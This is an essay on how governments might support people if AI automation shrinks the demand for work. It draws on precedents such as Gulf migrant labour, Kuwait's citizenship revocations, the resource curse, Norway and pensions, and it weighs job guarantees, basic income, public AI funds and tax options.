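Migrants make up over 91 percent of Qatar's population, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026), and the minimum wage is about $274 a month, a twentieth of the minimum pension for citizens. In practice, migrants still need a signed letter from their old employer to change jobs, and leaving an employer without permission is a crime. The law that protects other workers doesn't cover domestic workers, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights*. Human Rights Watch's *Qatar failure to pay contractors harms migrant workers* (2025) describes two subcontractors, one of which supplied labour to government agencies, that struggled to pay their workers when clients paid late.

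The treatment of these workers shows how little a rich state may do for people who live there without a claim on its income. The migrants get a share of that income only because employers need their work. Replacing them with machines would end this kind of abuse, so their treatment is no argument against automation. But most would presumably have to go home, and their families would lose the money they send.

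In an automated economy, a person's nationality would heavily influence whether they were more like a Qatari citizen or a migrant in Qatar. Barnett and colleagues reassure only citizens of high-income democracies, and all high-income countries together have only about a sixth of the world's people. A government can't easily tax machines in another country.

The divide could also appear inside rich countries. Gordon, in *UBI and Immigrants*, warns that if a country paid a basic income only to citizens, citizens could refuse unpleasant work, and foreigners without the payment would come to do it. She compares the result to a Gulf state. The risk exists mainly while machines can't do all the unpleasant work.

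Even citizens can lose their claim. Kuwait has stripped more than 50,000 people of their nationality in recent years, according to Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026). The government says it is acting against forgery and fraud. In *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*, a report for the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, Stockwood (2026) puts the number at about 70,000, or 250,000 to 300,000 including dependants. Many found out from lists in a newspaper and could not challenge the decision in court. They lost access to state jobs, pensions, health care and their bank accounts.

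The emir had dissolved Kuwait's elected parliament in 2024, so no legislature could object. The revocations have continued, and Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reported 33 more on 6 December. Any worker can lose a job, and governments sometimes seize property, but someone whose whole income comes from one government has no other source to turn to if that government withdraws it.

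### Rulers who don't need their people

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments look after people for two reasons. People pay taxes, so governments benefit from educating them and keeping them healthy. People can also threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. If AI systems did the work and governments taxed AI companies instead of workers, the first reason would disappear. Parents might still want human teachers, they write, but the government would have little reason to pay for schools.

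*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) adds that states also depend on people to staff the army, police and courts. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, but machines that replaced them might not.

The evidence comes from countries that live on oil or minerals. Economists use the term "resource curse" when such countries grow more slowly and have more poverty than others. One explanation is that their rulers don't need a productive population. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of minerals in the ground, but almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Decades of war could also explain that poverty, so comparisons between more similar countries are more useful.

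Drago and Laine take one such comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor around 1970, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades.

| Child deaths per 1,000 births | 1971 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
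| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

Oman's sultan spent the country's oil money on public services, while in Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept most of it. Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich autocrats tend to build welfare states when they face a serious threat of revolt, and the sultan faced an armed rebellion when he took power in 1970.

If they are right, the income itself doesn't determine how rulers treat people. Drago and Laine accept this but don't find it comforting, because a ruler who bought off a revolt could later return to repression, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolts much harder. They also point out that oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them, whereas AI will keep improving.

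### Norway, votes and pensions

The usual reply is Norway, which puts its oil money into a public fund worth over $300,000 a person and whose people are among the best off in the world. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway, because it had a stable democracy and an honest civil service long before it had oil. This is good news for the rich democracies, which would also have their institutions in place before machines took over the work.

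But Norway has always needed its people to work. Oil provides about 30 percent of the government's revenue, and most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay taxes on their wages. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can share a large windfall fairly while its people still work, but there is no example yet of a democracy that doesn't need their work at all.

People don't need a job to vote, and pensioners have used their votes effectively. Few of them can strike, but the US Congress raised Social Security benefits by 20 percent in 1972 alone, and British governments have protected the state pension from inflation almost every year since the early 2010s. British people who received poor relief, by contrast, could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1918, and Parliament treated them harshly.

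Votes have protected some people without jobs better than others. From 2016 to 2020, the British government froze most working-age benefits, which went to many people without jobs, while the state pension kept rising. Pensioners vote at higher rates, and almost everyone expects to become one. Far fewer people expect to be unemployed for long. Full automation might change that, because people without jobs would then be most of the electorate. The years before that look more dangerous for them, because if 10 or 20 percent of people had no job, they would still be a minority asking for money from taxpayers worried about their own jobs.

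A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies might also listen to those companies more than to voters. Barnett and colleagues think this fear is exaggerated, because the rich have not managed to abolish progressive taxes or welfare programmes. That is a fair point about the past century, but the rich needed other people's work throughout that time.

### What the precedents support

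The history shows that a rich country can afford to support a very large number of people without jobs, even for generations. It doesn't show that everyone would receive that support. The groups that did well had a claim that others recognised, through family, property, past work, or citizenship in a state that chose to share its income. Paupers, migrants and people stripped of their citizenship did much worse in the same countries.

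Most of the secure claims were also established before the money arrived or as it did. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and most pensioners earned their pensions while employers still needed them. This history supports acting early more than it supports relying on future generosity. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI while they still depend on workers and so have a reason to care what happens to them.

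## Should governments keep people in jobs or pay them without jobs?

If AI sharply reduces the demand for workers, governments could create jobs for people or pay them an income without a job. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, strongly favours jobs. He argues in *On AI* (2026) that full employment should remain the goal even if AI destroys jobs on a large scale. He objects to plans that would give every American the same payment, whether in cash or in shares.

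### The case for jobs

Sperling thinks such plans undervalue what people get from work besides money. There is good evidence that losing a job does harm. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that unemployment damages mental health and life satisfaction more than the lost income explains. In Denmark, people who lost their jobs when a plant closed had a 79 percent higher death rate that year, and their death rate was still 11 percent higher 20 years later.

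Most retired people, however, are satisfied with their lives. The exceptions are mainly the 20 to 30 percent who feel they had to retire. Unemployed people become happier when they reach retirement age, although their income and daily routine stay the same. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from lacking a job when other people expect you to have one. This harm might lessen if most people stopped working, but it would be worst if AI put one worker in ten out of a job and left the rest employed.

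Sperling also argues, like Bivens and Zipperer, that workers need full employment to share in productivity gains. Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, mainly credits unions with spreading the gains from the fast productivity growth of 1947 to 1973, when about a third of private-sector workers were union members.

His other objection is that equal payments would use up money that could create jobs. Sperling's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* puts the cost of a basic income at over $3 trillion a year. For half that, the government could fund 20 million jobs at $75,000 each. He wants most of them to be in care, teaching and counselling, where he sees a large unmet need. American schools, for example, have one psychologist for every 1,127 pupils.

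How much this matters depends on how much AI adds to output. The table applies Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030 to today's labour force and output (about $32 trillion).

| Scenario | Extra output a year | Unemployed people | Cost of a $75,000 job for each | Cost of $12,000 for every adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $0.5 trillion | 6.6 million | $0.5 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
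| Substantial | $2.7 trillion | 7.8 million | $0.6 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| Extreme | $10.4 trillion | 20.3 million | $1.5 trillion | $3.3 trillion |

In the first two scenarios, a basic income would cost more than everything AI adds, so Sperling's objection is strong. In the extreme scenario, the government could afford both. The comparison makes jobs look somewhat better than it should, because many people would pay for much of their own basic income through higher taxes. It also doesn't account for the fact that most unemployed people in the modest scenario would soon find work by themselves.

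### What job programmes have achieved

The Civilian Conservation Corps employed about three million poor young American men between 1933 and 1942. They planted forests and built parks for $30 a month, $25 of which went to their families, and lived in camps that provided food and medical care. In *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program*, Aizer, Early and colleagues traced about 25,000 of them through census, pension and death records. A year in the corps raised lifetime earnings by 5.2 percent and added about a year of life. Serving did not improve the men's employment or wages in the short run, so an ordinary evaluation a few years later would have found little benefit.

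Aizer and colleagues compared men who served longer with those who left sooner, because they had no suitable comparison group of men who never joined. Many men left for arbitrary reasons, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. But undernourished young men also gained from regular meals and medical care, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from having a job.

Austria ran a trial from October 2020 to March 2024 in Marienthal, a former factory village and the site of a famous 1930s study of mass unemployment. The public employment service guaranteed a job to every resident of the surrounding municipality who had been out of work for nine months or more. Most joined a social enterprise that did projects for the town and paid at least the minimum wage that unions and employers had agreed. Participation was voluntary, but nobody who was offered a job after the preparatory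 training refused it.

Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, randomly split the first 62 participants into two matched groups and started one group four months later. The people already working had more income, security, social contact and structure in their day, and felt more recognised by others. Their physical health hardly changed. Kasy and Lehner also compared the town with similar ones and found that the programme nearly eliminated long-term unemployment without pushing other people out of work.

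The guarantee also cost roughly what the government was already spending on unemployment benefits. INET Oxford, a research institute, gives a forecast cost of €29,841 per person per year, compared with about €30,000 for benefits. The guarantee would add to spending for someone who would otherwise have found a job, or in a country with much lower benefits.

Neither programme shows that a job is better than the same amount of money without one. Hussam and colleagues (2022) tested this in a camp for Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where people had little chance to work. They gave some refugees paid work and others cash alone. Work improved mental wellbeing but cash alone did not, and two-thirds of the workers said they would do the job unpaid. This is strong evidence for people who have nothing else to do, but it may not apply to retired people in rich countries, who have many more options.

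A job guarantee for 20 million people would also be a much larger undertaking than one for 62 people. If machines could do the guaranteed jobs as well as people, the wage would become a payment for turning up, as in some government offices in Kuwait. Sperling thinks this is unlikely because people will still want human carers and teachers.

### Shorter hours and different machines

Governments can also try to spread the remaining work over more people, continuing the long fall in working hours. In Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok points out that 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week both cut total hours by 40 percent, but a three-day week shares the free time among everyone. He suggests more public holidays and an AI dividend.

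In the extreme scenario for 2030, the number of cognitive jobs falls by 21.5 percent. A working week of about 31 hours would in principle keep all cognitive workers employed. But their hourly pay also falls by 11.5 percent in this scenario, so each would earn about 30 percent less a week than without AI. Shorter hours keep weekly pay the same only if hourly pay rises as hours fall. Sperling suggests moving to a 32-hour week if productivity grows exceptionally fast for several years. He adds that American employers would resist, because replacing 100 full-time workers with 125 on shorter weeks means buying health insurance for 25 more people.

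Another approach is to encourage technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. Sperling cites Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, who estimate that the United States taxes labour at about 26 percent and software and equipment at about 5 percent. If a worker and a machine each cost $100 before tax, the firm pays roughly $126 for the worker and $105 for the machine. A machine could cost up to 20 percent more than a worker before tax and still be cheaper for the firm. Equalising the rates would prevent automation that saves the firm money only because of the tax system.

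Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz go further and argue that governments should sometimes favour the less productive of two technologies. Suppose one raises output by 100 but cuts poor workers' pay by 20, so its owners gain 120. The other raises output by 95, all of which goes to its owners, and leaves workers' pay unchanged. If redistribution cost nothing, the first would be better, because its owners could compensate the workers and still gain 100. But if taxes waste 30 cents of each dollar raised, compensating the workers costs the owners 28.6 and leaves them with 91.4, which is less than the 95 from the other technology.

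Steering technology to help workers is effective only while wages are a large part of income. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, notes that steering becomes less powerful and less desirable as labour's role declines. A government would also have to predict which inventions will help workers, which is difficult.

### The case for phasing out work

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, ask what would be best if machines made human work worth very little. They imagine a planner who wants to maximize total welfare and can distribute work and income freely. As machines produce more, an additional dollar matters less to people and free time matters more. At some point, an hour of a person's free time is worth more than what they would have produced in it, and they should stop working.

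The table uses invented numbers. It assumes that when incomes double, people want twice as much money to give up an hour of free time.

| Income per person | Output that justifies an hour in a job someone dislikes | The same for a job they enjoy |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $10 | $2 |
| $120,000 | $30 | $6 |
| $400,000 | $100 | $20 |

Korinek and Juelfs conclude that society should phase out work starting with the people who produce least and like their jobs least. A person who produces $20 an hour should leave a disliked job once incomes reach $80,000, and one who produces $60 an hour should leave once they reach $240,000. Someone who enjoys a job enough might keep doing it even if its market value fell to zero.

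They therefore oppose making benefits conditional on work, since that forces people to give up free time to produce very little. They would direct benefits to those in need while most people still earn wages, and would prefer a basic income once nearly everyone needed support. Payments would also help people who kept working, because employers would have fewer applicants and would have to offer better pay and conditions. This partly answers Sperling's concern about bargaining power, though no employer would pay a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the job.

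Their conclusion depends on the planner sharing out the income from machines. If that income went only to the machines' owners, a displaced cleaner would have no reason to welcome the free time and would look for work at almost any wage. A government that discouraged work before arranging another source of income would make poor people poorer.

Much of the disagreement arises because Sperling writes about an economy where human work is useful but employers want less of it, while Korinek and Juelfs write about one where it has lost most of its value. They still differ on whether a government should pay for jobs that produce less than they cost. Suppose a $75,000 job produces $50,000 worth of care. The other $25,000 buys whatever the worker gets from having a job, plus any benefit to the community. Korinek and Juelfs accept that this could be worth paying for, for example if work keeps society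 stable or people underestimate how much they need a routine. But they expect that in the long run there will be cheaper ways to get the same benefits.

Volunteering may provide some of the benefits of a job. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which older adults who volunteered one or two hours a week had better health and a stronger sense of purpose, though healthier people are probably more likely to volunteer in the first place. They conclude that money alone would not be enough, and that people also need some choice over whether they work.

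### Cash, dividends or shares

Plans for paying people without jobs differ in who would own the machines.

| Scheme | What people receive | Who owns the machines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Equal cash payments out of taxes | Private owners | A later government can cut it |
| Public dividend from a state fund | A share of the fund's returns | The public, in part | Payments fall with share prices |
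| Universal basic capital | Shares or an account of their own | Citizens, in part | It takes decades to build up, and poor people may have to sell |

A basic income can start quickly but needs new tax revenue every year, while a fund needs a lot of capital before it can pay out. Paying each of America's 276 million adults $1,000 a month would cost $3.3 trillion a year. To cover that with a 5 percent annual payout, a fund would have to hold about $66 trillion, more than a third of all U.S. household wealth.

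The largest formal proposal of 2026 is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026), the bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in their shares. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, puts the fund's estimated value at about $7 trillion. An independent commission would manage the fund and could block company decisions that harmed the public. A first dividend of 5 percent would pay everyone about $1,000 a year. The bill has not become law.

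That payment would be less than a week's pay for the median full-time worker. If AI shares halved in price, the dividend would drop to $500 unless the fund sold more shares. Norway's fund spreads this risk over thousands of companies, whereas Sanders's would start with shares in a single industry.

Public ownership could also make governments too friendly to AI companies. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. A government whose voters received AI dividends would have a reason to protect AI profits, even when it ought to restrict the companies.

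Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed an American Equity Fund, which would tax large companies and private land at 2.5 percent a year and pay every adult a dividend. Sperling estimates that it would cost $3.6 trillion a year, or about $13,000 per adult. Elon Musk expects a "universal high income" but has not explained how governments would pay for it. The economist Noreena Hertz objects that both men would leave the machines with their current owners, who could then decide how much everyone else got. Public ownership of half the shares would address this objection, though only in countries with large AI companies.

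Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, want people to own a stake themselves. A 2025 American law already does this on a small scale by putting $1,000 in an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5 percent after inflation, that would grow to about $2,400 by the age of 18. Even $10,000 at birth would take 65 years to reach about $238,000, which could pay around $9,500 a year. Giving every newborn $10,000 would cost only about $36 billion a year, but it would do nothing for a 45-year-old who lost a job in 2030.

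Other proposals would not pay everyone equally. Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, wants a "digital dividend" for people at the bottom and middle of the income distribution, according to the university's Ford School. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Bruenig (2026) thinks governments already have the tools they need, such as unemployment benefits and free education. These proposals would cost less than equal payments, but officials would have to decide who qualified.

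### Do people stop working when they get money?

Alaska has paid a yearly dividend from its oil fund to nearly every resident since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had similar employment before the dividend began. The share of Alaskans with a job did not fall, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think that some people worked less but that spending the dividend created jobs for others.

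OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped to fund, ran a larger experiment and published its results in 2024. It gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen low-income adults in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to 2,000 others. Compared with the $50 group, people on $1,000 were 2 percentage points less likely to be in work and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their yearly income apart from the payments was about $1,500 lower, or about 12 cents less for each dollar they received.

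Even among lottery winners, who received larger sums, Chan and colleagues report that 85 to 89 percent of those in American and Swedish studies kept working. The average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American ones. Many Swedish winners took longer holidays or cut their hours. Over their lifetimes, winners earned about 11 cents less for each dollar won.

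Golosov and colleagues (2024) found a much bigger drop in earnings in American tax records, about 50 cents for each dollar of extra yearly income. The gap probably comes partly from how researchers spread a prize over the years after the win and partly from real differences between the two countries. Even with the larger drop, many people keep working after they receive a lot of money.

This evidence is useful for judging a modest payment in today's economy, but it is weak evidence about an automated economy. A dividend of $1,000 covers about a week of living expenses, so almost everyone who receives it still needs a job. OpenResearch's participants knew their payments would end after three years, and someone who gives up a career for a temporary payment may not be able to return to it. Lottery winners live among people who work, and more winners might have stopped working if all their friends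 had stopped too.

In each case the money also came from outside, from oil, donors or lottery ticket sales. A national basic income would need taxes that might themselves reduce work or investment. If machines do most of the work, the fear that people will stop working matters less. It would then matter more whether people without jobs lived well and whether the payments continued, and a three-year trial provides little evidence on either.

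### Taxes when wages shrink

Wages are the main source of American tax revenue. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) examines what governments could tax once wages shrink, and its answer changes as automation advances.

They favour taxing consumption while AI is replacing workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Owners pay these taxes too, whenever they spend their profits. Suppose someone has $100 and can invest it at 5 percent a year for 14 years. Without taxes, that person can spend $100 now or $198 later. If the government takes 25 percent of all spending, the choice is between $75 worth of goods now and $148 worth later, so waiting still nearly doubles what the money buys. If it instead takes 25 percent of the yearly return, the choice is between $100 now and $167 later, which makes investing less attractive.

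Consumption taxes also reduce what wages can buy, so at present they discourage work much as income taxes do. This effect shrinks as fewer people depend on wages.

A consumption tax can pay for a basic income without hurting poor people. American households spend about $22 trillion a year, so a 15 percent tax on all spending would raise about $3.3 trillion, enough for $12,000 per adult. An adult who spent $30,000 would pay $4,500 and be $7,500 better off. Anyone who spent more than $80,000 would pay more than they received.

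Trammell and Patel object that consumption taxes leave ownership concentrated, and that objection applies here too. If an owner earns $1 million and spends $100,000, a 15 percent tax takes only $15,000 that year, and the owner can invest the rest in more machines.

Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to raise too little later, if AI systems come to use much of what the economy produces. A tax that takes a quarter of consumption collects 17.5 percent of output when people consume 70 percent of it. The same tax collects only 2.5 percent if people consume 10 percent because most output goes into new chips, power stations and data centres. The government would then have to tax the AI systems directly.

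They compare taxing machines to harvesting a forest, where cutting more now leaves less to grow. Suppose a stock of machines worth 100 grows 18 percent a year before tax, as in Korinek and Suh's simulation. A yearly tax of 15 percent of its value raises 15 at first but slows growth to 3 percent. A tax of 5 percent raises only 5 at first but slows growth to 13 percent, so it collects more each year after about 12 years. The best rate depends on how long people are willing to wait. Someone who has just lost a job can't wait 12 years, which is an argument for borrowing against future revenue or starting with a higher rate.

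### What if the capital moves?

Investors can move their money to countries with lower taxes, which is why Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital. This is mostly a problem for taxes on machines and profits. A consumption tax is harder to avoid, because people pay it where they live. Korinek and Juelfs also recommend taxing land, which can't move.

Sanders's one-time tax would take shares in companies that already exist, so moving abroad later would not get them back. But investors might fear a second tax and start their next company in another country. A public fund that bought shares at market prices would not scare them away in the same way, and like Norway's fund, it could also buy foreign shares. However, the government would have to find the money before the shares became expensive.

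Most countries have no large AI companies to tax and little money to invest. Hertz proposes an International AI Dividend Fund, paid for by a small levy on the profits or computing use of the biggest AI and cloud companies. It would send the money to the countries that automation hurt most. She admits that this would be politically difficult, since the companies' home governments would have to agree to send some of the revenue abroad.
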